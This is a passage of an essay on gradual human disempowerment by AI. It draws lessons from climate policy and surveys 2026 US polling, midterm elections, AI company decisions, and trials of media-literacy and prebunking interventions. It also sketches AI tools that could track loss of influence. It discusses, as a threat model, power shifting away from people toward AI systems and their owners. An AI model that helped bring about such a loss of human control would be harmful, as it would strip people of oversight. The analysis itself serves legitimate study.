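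Neither experiment produced anything like the change among the husbands in Riyadh, who had held back because of what other people might think. Visible agreement can remove that fear of standing out, as it does in threshold models, but it doesn't lower the price of replacing a gas boiler, which is more likely to be why someone puts it off.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Perhaps better communication would work where these messages failed. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) asked experts for the most promising approaches and tested 11 of them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some presented the scientific consensus, corrected misjudgments of public opinion or made climate change feel closer in time and place. A control group read a literary passage.

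To measure effort as well as opinion, the researchers gave everyone a tedious task. Participants could search pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they completed, up to eight. The table shows the most successful approach for each outcome.

| Outcome | Most successful approach | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, from 0 to 100 | Making it feel closer | +2.3 points |
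| Support for climate policies, from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a climate fact on social media | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1 percentage points |
| Trees planted | None | No increase |

People became a good deal more willing to share a fact, which takes a few seconds, but no more willing to do boring work. Four of the approaches reduced tree planting, including all three that did best on the other outcomes. These four also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five approaches increased planting, including the scientific consensus and the correction about public opinion. This analysis was exploratory and needs a new trial to confirm it.

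The average participant already scored about 86 out of 100 on belief in climate change, which left little room for improvement. A trial based on a few minutes of reading also can't measure the effects of decades of news, schooling and argument. Still, the results suggest that a better message probably won't turn existing concern into effort.

Some popular messages may never have been a good idea. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports a 2025 trial of many approaches, in which telling people their personal carbon footprint did not change their behavior, but other strategies were more effective. The oil company British Petroleum first developed and promoted footprint calculators. Whatever the company intended, a calculator directs attention to the customer's choices instead of the company's. Lukes had this kind of effect in mind when he wrote about power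 that shapes what people think to complain about.

### Did awareness work after all?

The response looks much better compared with what might have happened otherwise. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the world was on course for about 4°C of warming when governments signed the Paris Agreement, and is on course for 2.8°C under current policies. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions growth averaged 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but only 0.8% a year since 2016. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), clean electricity met all growth in global demand for electricity in 2025, and global emissions may be about to peak.

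UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in its 2024 report to 2.8°C in its 2025 report, but *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to changes in method. The projection was still 2.8°C in 2026. Climate Action Tracker, which makes its own projections, thinks overall progress has stalled for five years because setbacks in some countries have canceled out advances in others.

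It is also hard to say how much of the progress came from public awareness. Countries where more people think everyone should fight global warming tend to have passed more climate laws, but the correlation is only 0.20. If the relationship is linear, differences in opinion account for about 4% of the differences in the number of laws. The laws may also have shaped opinion, rather than the other way around.

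Solar power shows how awareness can matter without a mobilized majority. Germany's Green Party won 6.7% of the vote in 1998 and joined a coalition government as the junior partner. It pushed for a law that in 2000 guaranteed generous prices for renewable electricity, when solar panels were far too expensive to compete. German buyers helped create a mass market, Chinese factories expanded to supply it, and the price of panels fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2020. Many people now buy panels just to save money, and governments also want them because imported fuel leaves a country exposed to foreign crises.

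Hardly anyone would have subsidized such expensive panels without understanding the climate problem, so understanding did come first here. But the people whose understanding mattered most were an organized minority with seats in government. This fits Hadshar's view that a few well-placed people can be enough, and also the view that knowledge needs an organization behind it. Awareness took decades to make the better choice cheaper, but it helped a great deal once it had.

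### How far the comparison carries over to AI

| Feature | Climate change | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm arrives | Slowly, spread over many people | Slowly, spread over many people |
| Who profits from the cause | Fossil fuel producers and heavy users | AI companies and employers that replace staff |
| How people can measure it | Temperatures and emissions | No agreed measure |
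| What experts think | Near-unanimous about the cause | Divided about whether it will happen |
| Power to respond as the harm grows | Most people keep their votes and jobs | The harm itself reduces people's power |
| Who gets hurt early | Often poor people in hot countries | Possibly workers in rich democracies |
| Profitable substitutes | Solar, wind, batteries | None obvious so far |

Most of the differences suggest that disempowerment would be harder to stop than climate change. Climate campaigners have had temperature measurements, a scientific consensus and a public that kept its power throughout, and the response has still been too slow. A society that delays on climate faces greater harm later but can usually still act. It may lose that ability entirely if it delays on disempowerment and AI meanwhile makes most people's labor and taxes unnecessary.

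Political action could be easier on AI than on climate change because automation divides the interests of workers and employers. Miners and mine owners often opposed climate policy together because both depended on coal, whereas the freight company's drivers have every reason to oppose their employer over the new software. The drivers also live in the country whose laws they want to change and would lose pay themselves, while many victims of climate change live abroad or are not yet born. The issue could therefore be a much higher priority for them than climate is for most voters. But consumers who like cheap deliveries may side with the company, just as drivers in France defended cheap fuel.

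The lack of a profitable substitute may matter more. Drago and Laine's proposal to develop technologies that keep ordinary people economically useful is probably the nearest equivalent of the early solar subsidies. A government or another patient buyer would have to pay for tools that initially cost more than replacing people. Nobody knows whether such tools would ever become cheaper than full automation. If they didn't, the subsidy would have to continue for as long as people wanted to stay economically useful.

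Natural experiments in the history of climate policy could separate the rival explanations. When a coal mine closes because its seam is exhausted, the local industry weakens even though no one's opinion about the climate has changed. If the district's legislators then began voting for climate bills while their constituents' views stayed the same, the industry's power had been the obstacle. A flood or heat wave, by contrast, raises concern without changing who owns the power plants. If legislators changed their votes after disasters but not after mine closures, the obstacle had been the low priority people gave to climate change. Researchers could also test for pluralistic ignorance among legislators by telling a randomly chosen group how many of their constituents support a particular bill and then recording their votes.

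## Public concern about AI and what it has changed

Most Americans now say they are worried about AI, and in November 2026 they elected a new Congress. That makes the United States an early test of whether concern about AI leads to action sooner than concern about the climate did. For gradual disempowerment, it also matters whether people's worry is about losing influence.

### What people are worried about

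In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. More were concerned than excited: 52% said they were more concerned, up slightly from 50% a year earlier, and 9% said they were more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that worry about job losses is also rising.

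Pollsters have also asked about more specific worries. The table draws on a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported by Semafor, an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a Pew survey described in *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*.

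| Subject | Answer | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Nearly 8 in 10 expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade | Gallup and Bentley, 2026 |
| Workers | About 8 in 10 say protecting them should be a high priority for the government | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| Control of AI | About 8 in 10 say the same about keeping AI under human control | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| Human survival | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
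| Personal say | 57% think they have little or no control over how AI is used in their lives, and 61% want more | Pew, 2025 |

None of these questions is about gradual disempowerment. "Human control" probably makes most people think of a machine that disobeys, but the drivers at the freight company could lose all their influence even if every AI system there obeyed its owner. The Pew question is about a person's own life, and someone who can't get past her bank's chatbot may still think her vote counts as much as ever.

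Two findings come a little closer to concern about disempowerment. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, so the question of who controls the technology does matter to many Americans. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control." This is one adviser's impression, but it describes the feeling that a slow loss of influence might produce.

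Worry about jobs could also lead people to the problem of disempowerment. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026) that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If Duvenaud is right that being needed protects people, Theusch's job is also part of his political power. But a government could answer his worry with a monthly payment, which would replace his wages without restoring that power.

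### Who stopped the ban on state AI laws?

In mid-2025 Congress came close to barring states from regulating AI for several years. On Sunday, June 29, Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have kept a version of the ban. The next day, the editor of the newsletter Transformer wrote that AI safety advocates should reckon with losing every major policy fight. Less than 24 hours later, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts, Blackburn abandoned the deal, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

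Blackburn said she opposed the ban because it could let technology companies keep exploiting children and artists. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors, who had their own powers to protect, had also opposed it. The episode is better evidence that organized officials can block a bill than that senators were following opinion polls. That December, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws another way, with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

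### A resignation that 100 million people may have seen

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor his former employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 104 million views within a day, but gives no source for the figure. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, also described a surge of public attention.

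The surge seems to have changed general opinion very little. In the Quinnipiac poll released three weeks later, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. People may have become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in their daily lives. The attention may also have mattered more to people inside the industry, since by early October the leaders of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Coxon, who understood the danger from the inside but could do no more about it than leave and tell everyone else, is an example of the well-placed person whom Hadshar hopes to inform.

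### Did AI decide any votes in the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls AI a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the power bills that many voters blame on data centers. Estimates of how much voters cared differ greatly.

| Survey | What people answered | Share naming AI or data centers |
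|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC exit poll | Whether data centers and AI were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

Question wording explains most of the gap. A voter who can name only one issue will probably pick the cost of living, but if asked separately about data centers, she can also call them a major factor, along with several other issues. Opinion on climate change is similar, in that many people want action but few rank climate as their top issue.

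Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) disagrees, although it concedes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer separated them. If so, voters had changed some politicians' positions before the election. Mamo saw signs of this in the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, though he said he hadn't seen their private polling. Hashim's conclusion about votes fits the surveys better, but Reason may still be right about the candidates.

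Voters had much more effect where they could decide the issue directly. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. A voter who ranks data centers sixth among her concerns can't do much about them by choosing a senator, but she can vote against one in a ballot measure without giving up anything on the other five issues. Voters also respond to cost. Washington State's voters rejected a carbon fee that would have raised gasoline prices, whereas blocking a data center looks like a way to keep bills down. The towns that held these votes were probably the ones where opponents had already organized, so the results don't show how the rest of the country would vote.

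Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the data center capacity that companies plan to add in the United States. It is unclear whether this would reduce disempowerment. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes the journalist Casey Newton's point that companies can build in other states or countries instead. Employers in a town that blocks a data center can also still rely on AI software.

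### Campaign money on both sides

According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the election by November 6. (Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.) Groups that favor more regulation spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that oppose strict regulation spent $27.9 million, much of it from technology investors and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

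The main industry network, Leading the Future, lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Two groups that wanted to make AI money a political liability targeted ten candidates, or 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both targeted, is counted twice. All ten lost, but nine of them were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The results for Public First, a network that backed safety-minded candidates in both parties, show how much party mattered, since its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost.

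The industry's $27.9 million was not enough to protect its allies from a national swing, which might make legislators less afraid of its next campaign. But the results don't show that pro-safety money beat industry money. The campaign to regulate AI companies also did not simply represent the public, since one of those companies, Anthropic, funded a good part of it by giving $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. People who see power as the main leverage point would say that voters mostly watched two parts of the industry argue over how it should be regulated.

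### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of the inquiries lawmakers have promised in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on chip exports, military AI, cybersecurity and how companies test their models. Except for model testing, these topics mostly concern the Trump administration's conduct. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) warns that subpoenas are hard to enforce.

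Hashim predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a law requiring companies to have their most powerful models tested and approved. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By WilmerHale's count in mid-November, with a few races undecided, Democrats had 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, so they would need up to 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a law anyway, because he hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition. Newton is less hopeful about Congress, which argued about social media for years after 2016 and never passed meaningful regulation.

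In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, which makes it harder for voters to reward whichever party acts.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller experiments would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

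The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length. The delay therefore gains almost no time by itself, though it could matter more if other companies copied it.

Public pressure might have contributed to the delay, but so might several other things that fall. Researchers had quit, and Democrats had won the power to subpoena. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to look responsible and to hurry. In October, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected demands from AI safety researchers that the company stop without waiting for its rivals. One came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and complained that Amodei had proposed pacing AI development without being willing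 to do it alone. Amodei and his staff may also have judged that they needed the time. All of this came before the delay, so the timing can't show which factors mattered. Amodei's stated reasons don't involve public opinion.

### What to watch for in 2027

People who put public understanding first should expect Congress to act on what voters already understand, such as electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and to do little to protect human influence, because hardly anyone is asking for that yet. If even the popular measures failed, that would count against their view. Americans already want independent safety standards, so public ignorance would be a poor explanation if a bill to create them died in committee or Trump vetoed it.

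The power-first position predicts that data centers will move to places where they face less opposition, that federal rules will spare the largest companies, and that companies will pause only when they lose little by doing so. A strict law passed despite the united opposition of the leading AI companies would count against the bleakest version of this view, in which ordinary people have already lost their influence. It would be consistent with Duvenaud's version, in which people still have leverage but will lose it later. A law that Anthropic supported would be weaker evidence against either version.

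If knowledge and organization grow together, the towns that fought data centers should go on to do more about AI than towns that were equally worried but never organized. Groups in Ohio, which held almost 20 of the 41 ballot measures, might take up layoffs or automated decisions next, with a better idea of who makes those decisions and how to stop them. If these groups break up once the construction plans are gone, or turn out to understand AI no better than their neighbors, they will no longer be a promising example for the third position.

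Pollsters could make these predictions easier to judge by asking people every year whether they expect AI to give them more or less influence over their employer and their government. Researchers could then compare legislators whose constituents increasingly expected to lose influence with those whose constituents worried only about their power bills, and see whether the first group became more willing to protect human decision-making than the second. Congress could also ask Anthropic for records of its internal discussions about the delay, which would show whether anyone mentioned the public before the company made its decision.

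## Can a population's judgment be improved on purpose?

People who put perception first need a way to improve it. Giving people facts about local spending or climate science has often changed little. Another approach is to teach them to judge which claims to believe. If that skill lasted, it would be more useful than any single fact, because people could apply it to threats nobody had warned them about.

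Skeptics say that nobody knows how to improve the judgment of a whole population. They argue that training millions of people is slow or expensive, that what people learn wears off, and that teachers have to guess who needs the training and what it should cover. The Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), a guide for policymakers, is cautious for similar reasons. *Countering Disinformation Key Takeaways* (Bateman and Jackson, 2024), a summary of the guide, says that researchers poorly understand even the most-studied remedies and that progress will take decades.

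### A small dose of manipulation

*Prebunking* means warning people about a manipulation technique or false claim before they encounter it. The most popular kind is modeled on vaccination. It warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five 90-second cartoons. Each explained one manipulation technique, such as scapegoating or pretending there are only two options, with funny, fictional examples so that viewers wouldn't get defensive about their politics. In six online experiments, 6,464 Americans watched one of the cartoons or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. About half the posts used the technique, and the rest were neutral versions.

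The cartoons made people better at telling the two kinds of post apart, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations depending on the technique. (An effect of 0.5 would put the average viewer ahead of about 69% of people who hadn't seen the cartoon.) People's choices about what they would share improved less, by 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations in the first five experiments.

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the cartoons as ads on YouTube. Within a day, some of the people who had watched for at least 30 seconds saw a single headline and had to name the technique it used. One headline claimed that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing at all. Across 22,632 answers, viewers were right about 5 percentage points more often than a similar group who hadn't seen the ads. The difference was just below the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest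 them.

Each view cost about five cents, so showing a cartoon once to 200 million people would cost $10 million. In the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*, Van der Linden said the method could reach hundreds of millions of people. That seems right, but each view achieves little. It takes about 20 views, or about a dollar, to produce one more person who can name a technique the next day.

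Even that may be optimistic. Viewers could skip the ads, and those who watched a cartoon about manipulation may already have been more attentive than those who skipped it. Every headline in the YouTube test used a manipulation technique, so someone who saw manipulation everywhere would have scored well.

### How quickly people forget

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of prebunking and followed participants for about a month. The first was a text defending the scientific consensus on climate change against a misleading petition. The second was *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread invented misinformation to learn how it works. The third was the cartoon about emotional language. Some participants also got a booster after eight to ten days.

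The table gives effects in standard deviations. Each format had its own test, so the rows show how fast each effect faded but can't be used to rank the formats.

| Format | Right away | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | None detected | None detected |
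| Cartoon | 0.30 | Not shown | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Most of the forgetting happened early. Maertens and colleagues also write that the videos' effect lost statistical significance within two weeks without a booster, so the cartoon's result is less secure than it looks. They found that taking a test can work as a booster, so people in an experiment may remember more than people who only see an ad.

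How well people remembered the lesson was the best predictor of how long it protected them. For the cartoon, a booster that repeated how to spot emotional language worked best (0.44), while one that only reminded people of the threat did about as well as no booster (0.26). This suggests that when warning the public about losing influence to AI, frightening people again adds little unless they also relearn what to look for.

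Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), a review of evidence from poorer countries, concludes that governments should run cheap campaigns just before elections, when people need them most. A slow loss of influence has no such date, so a country would have to keep paying for boosters. At YouTube's prices, a monthly cartoon would cost only 60 cents per person per year. The bigger problem is that nobody has tested whether people would still watch the twentieth booster, or whether it would still work.

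### The same tips in America and India

In 2017 Facebook showed users in 14 countries a list of tips for spotting false news, such as being skeptical of shocking headlines. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess et al., 2020) tested versions of these tips around elections in the United States and India by asking people to rate the accuracy of real headlines, including some that fact-checkers had found false.

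| Sample | People | College graduates | Rated false headlines accurate: without tips → with tips | A few weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 4,907 | 32% | 32% → 24% | 33% → 29% |
| India, online | 3,273 | 76% | 49% → 44% | No effect detected |
| Rural northern India, in person | 3,744 | 6% | About 62%, no detectable change | No effect detected |

The tips had no measurable effect on the rural sample, where people were also the most likely to believe false headlines. Only 11% of them used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online Indian sample, so advice about judging online posts had little to do with how they got their news. The interviewers also read the headlines aloud, which may have made the task harder.

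Guess and colleagues tracked what some of the Americans read online and found no measurable change in visits to false news sites, mainstream sites or fact-checkers. So people got better at rating headlines when a researcher asked them to, but apparently kept the same reading habits.

### Four lessons in Bihar

The most encouraging trial took place in India's poorest state. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (*Countering Misinformation Early*, 2025) worked with a state agency to offer classes to about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, students took four 90-minute lessons on misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students in the other villages took conversational English, so that both groups took a special course.

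The lessons covered bias, how to check a source and how to talk to a relative who shares false claims. They used health examples because false beliefs about health can be deadly. In the English group, 55% of students believed that exorcism cures snake bites.

| Who took the test | What they judged | When | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Health claims | Within weeks | 0.32 |
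| Students | Health claims | 4 months later | 0.26 |
| Students | Political news, which the course never covered | 4 months later | 0.31 |
| One parent or guardian | Health claims | 4 months later | 0.27 |

These results counter much of the skeptics' case. The improvement lasted far better than the improvement from a cartoon, carried over to a new subject during a national election, and spread to adults who never attended the course. Amar and colleagues also found no sign that students resisted because of their families' politics. The course cost $4.84 per student, and they estimate it would cost less than $1 with existing teachers and materials.

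The project hired 50 teachers, including journalists and fact-checkers, from 400 applicants for the misinformation course, while a separate consultant recruited the English teachers, so some of the effect could come from better teaching. Ordinary schools in Bihar, where teachers are often absent, might not get the same results. The students had also volunteered, before they knew which course they would get.

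The students' behavior changed less than their judgment. Overall, the course made them no more likely to offer to fight rumors in their community, or to choose a newspaper over an entertainment magazine as a prize. Boys did become more willing to act. Girls improved as much as boys at spotting falsehoods but became no more willing to act, probably because local norms discourage girls from confronting people in public. This again shows that reasoning capacity differs from coordination capacity, since a girl who knows a rumor is false may still have good reason to keep quiet.

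Amar and colleagues believe the Bihar trial is the first rigorous trial of a sustained classroom course on misinformation, so others need to repeat it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes mostly short-term benefits from earlier school programs on health claims, and warns that researchers may not have published their failures. According to Schoenberger, who wrote about the trial for a general audience, the next study will compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools.

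### Better judgment, or just more doubt?

A person can reject more false news by rejecting more news. Suppose a player of *Bad News* rated her trust in headlines on a seven-point scale, giving true ones 5 and false ones 3 before the game, then 4 and 2 afterward. She now trusts false headlines less but is no better at telling them from true ones, because both ratings fell by one point.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) surveyed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced false beliefs but also made people more skeptical of accurate information. Similarly, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that media-literacy tips made American adults doubt both accurate and inaccurate news about cancer.

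This side effect matters because most news is true. In Guess and colleagues' online Indian sample, the tips lowered belief in false headlines by 5 points and in mainstream ones by 3. If 10 of every 100 stories a person reads are false, the tips would, on average, stop her from believing half a false story and nearly three true ones. They would make her beliefs more accurate overall only if more than about 37% of what she reads is false.

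The American results were better. Guess and colleagues estimated that with the tips, people would correctly judge 64.6% of the stories they actually read, up from 62.9%, because the tips mostly increased doubt about lesser-known outlets that few people visit. In both the American and the Bihar trials, the added doubt about true news had disappeared by the follow-up, but some of the improvement remained. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, a Hungarian study, similarly found less belief in false political news after four weeks and no change in belief in true news.

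Whether inoculation improves discernment at all is more contested. The dispute depends on signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. An operator who reports every flicker as a plane will never miss one, but he isn't good at spotting planes. The theory treats his ability to tell planes from noise as separate from his general readiness to say "plane".

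Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that two of them had applied this method to earlier studies of *Bad News*. In all but two cases, the game made people call more headlines false without improving their ability to tell true from false. In one exception, the true headlines were so famous that almost everyone already believed them. The other was an Indian study of 1,002 adults, which used different headlines before and after the game, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that study with 150 Indians and swapped the sets for half of them, the improvement disappeared.

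Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Two of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, helped develop the YouTube cartoons. That is a reason to seek an independent check, but not to dismiss the result. Seabrooke and colleagues' sample was too small to detect a very small improvement. Inoculation most likely improves discernment, but by less than the early studies of the game suggested.

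People may not need much of this training. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that when asked, people rate true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. If they still share false news, the problem may be that they don't stop to check it, or don't want to.

### Who should learn what?

The objection about targeting covers several problems, one of which is reaching the people who need help. The Americans who absorbed Facebook's tips were more often college graduates and knew more about politics than those who didn't. The YouTube ads went only to people who had recently watched political or news videos. The Bihar lessons show that a government can reach poor teenagers who rarely use the internet, but few adults will attend four lessons, and adults can learn from their children only if they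 have children in school.

Another problem is choosing what to teach when nobody knows what the threat will look like. Lessons about specific facts seem easier to remember, while lessons about techniques apply more widely. Bihar's students applied health lessons to politics, but both tasks involved judging whether a claim was true.

The freight company's commentary might contain only true, calmly worded claims, such as that automated trucks have fewer accidents and make deliveries cheaper. None of the five cartoons would help a reader notice that the company had paid for the commentary, or that it left out the drivers' loss of bargaining power. But a driver's furious post about losing his house might well look like emotional manipulation. One of the YouTube test headlines described a sick old person who begged for help at a hospital and got terrible care after an enormous wait. The correct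 answer was "emotional language", whether or not the story was true. If people learn to distrust angry language, they may start to discount true complaints from the people with the most reason to be angry, and to trust anyone who can pay for calm writing.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as better judgment. This is fairly easy for snake bites, because doctors know which treatments work. But experts disagree about whether AI is disempowering people, so a teacher who marked "yes" as the right answer would be teaching an opinion. Working with a government can also limit what a course covers. The Bihar project did so, and as a result the course avoided politics and the researchers couldn't ask families which party they supported.

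Powerful organizations could also use these methods for their own ends. A company expecting a union drive could show its staff a cartoon warning that organizers will tell emotional stories and blame management, so that staff dismiss true grievances before hearing them. Google's Jigsaw unit helped design the YouTube cartoons, which seem fair, but a company in that position can warn people about some kinds of persuasion and leave out its own. Politicians who benefit from misinformation may refuse to put such lessons in schools, a worry Schoenberger also reports.

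### Are a few well-placed people enough?

Hadshar thinks better tools for a few well-placed people could be enough, which largely answers the objections about scale and durability. Giving 5,000 journalists, judges and officials a $5,000 course would cost $25 million, and people who use a tool at work every day don't need a refresher. Hadshar's view also fits Guess and colleagues' finding that people who already knew more about politics were more likely to absorb the tips.

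It is less convincing on targeting a small group. Choosing a few thousand people is easier than reaching a whole country, but someone has to choose them, and a government that wanted to weaken oversight would deliberately choose badly. A small group is also easier to bribe, dismiss or flatter, and some of its members may gain from the loss they are supposed to notice. A journalist who uncovers a slow loss of influence also still needs readers who care.

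None of the trials described here tested Hadshar's claim, because their participants were students, survey respondents and YouTube viewers. Her argument is a good reason to try training journalists and regulators first, since it would be cheap and could help a lot, but it isn't evidence that the training would work.

### Spotting a lie and noticing a trend

All these trials measured whether people could judge a post, a headline or a source. In a systematic review of misinformation in education, Gopalan et al. (2026) note that media-literacy programs have worked mostly against online misinformation. Someone could answer every question in these trials correctly and still miss gradual disempowerment, because every report about it might be true. To notice it, they would have to remember how things stood years ago, connect changes at work with changes in government, and ask who gained from them.

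Researchers could test whether training helps people notice a gradual loss of influence. They could show participants ten years of news from a simulated town, one year at a time, with every story accurate. In some versions, residents would slowly lose their say over decisions, while in others, different people would take over the decisions without anyone losing influence. It would suggest the training helped if trained participants noticed the loss sooner than untrained ones, without reporting it in towns where it wasn't happening.

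A randomly chosen third of schools would teach an ordinary media-literacy course. Another third would teach students to compare each year with the starting point and to trace who benefits, and the rest would teach English. The researchers would test everyone after a year, and run the same trial with local journalists and council members. If ordinary media literacy helped people notice a slow loss of influence, existing programs would already be useful against disempowerment. If only the new course helped, schools would need to change what they teach. If only the journalists and council members improved, Hadshar's narrower strategy would be the better choice. If nobody improved, training people to notice the loss would look like a poor plan, and people would probably need a published measure of their influence or a tool that tracked the trend for them.

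## Using AI to see what AI is doing to human influence

If people can't easily learn to notice a slow loss of influence, AI might detect it for them. Software that can read ten years of council minutes, contracts and company filings can compare each year with the first. But people would then be relying on AI to detect whether they rely on it too much.

### What the tools would do

Forethought, where Hadshar works, has described such tools in some detail. *Design Sketches* (2025) covers tools for working out what to trust, and *AI tools for strategic awareness* covers tools that help people understand their own situation. The last column of the table applies these tools to the freight company's drivers.

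| Tool | What it would do | How the drivers might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Context notes | Attach a short note to misleading content anywhere online, if a large majority of readers would find it helpful | See what an advertisement about automated trucks leaves out |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Flag sentences that mislead or misrepresent a source | Check the company's letter to staff |
| Reliability tracking | Score a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises | Find out whether the chief executive kept earlier promises about jobs |
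| Provenance tracing | Show where a claim came from | Find out who paid for a safety study |
| Forecasts on demand | Estimate how likely an event is | Ask whether the depot will close within two years |
| Scenario planning | Explore what might follow from a decision | Compare striking now with waiting |
| Automated analysis of public information | Make self-serving behavior easy to see | Spot the company's lobbying on liability |

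Context notes already exist on the social network X, where a note appears only if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots now write some of the notes. Most of the other tools are prototypes or ideas.

Provenance tracing would do most for the drivers, because the company's commentary can mislead them even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a columnist writes that automated trucks have 40% fewer accidents. The tool would work roughly like this:

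1. It splits the column into separate claims and marks each one as fact or opinion, and as new or borrowed.
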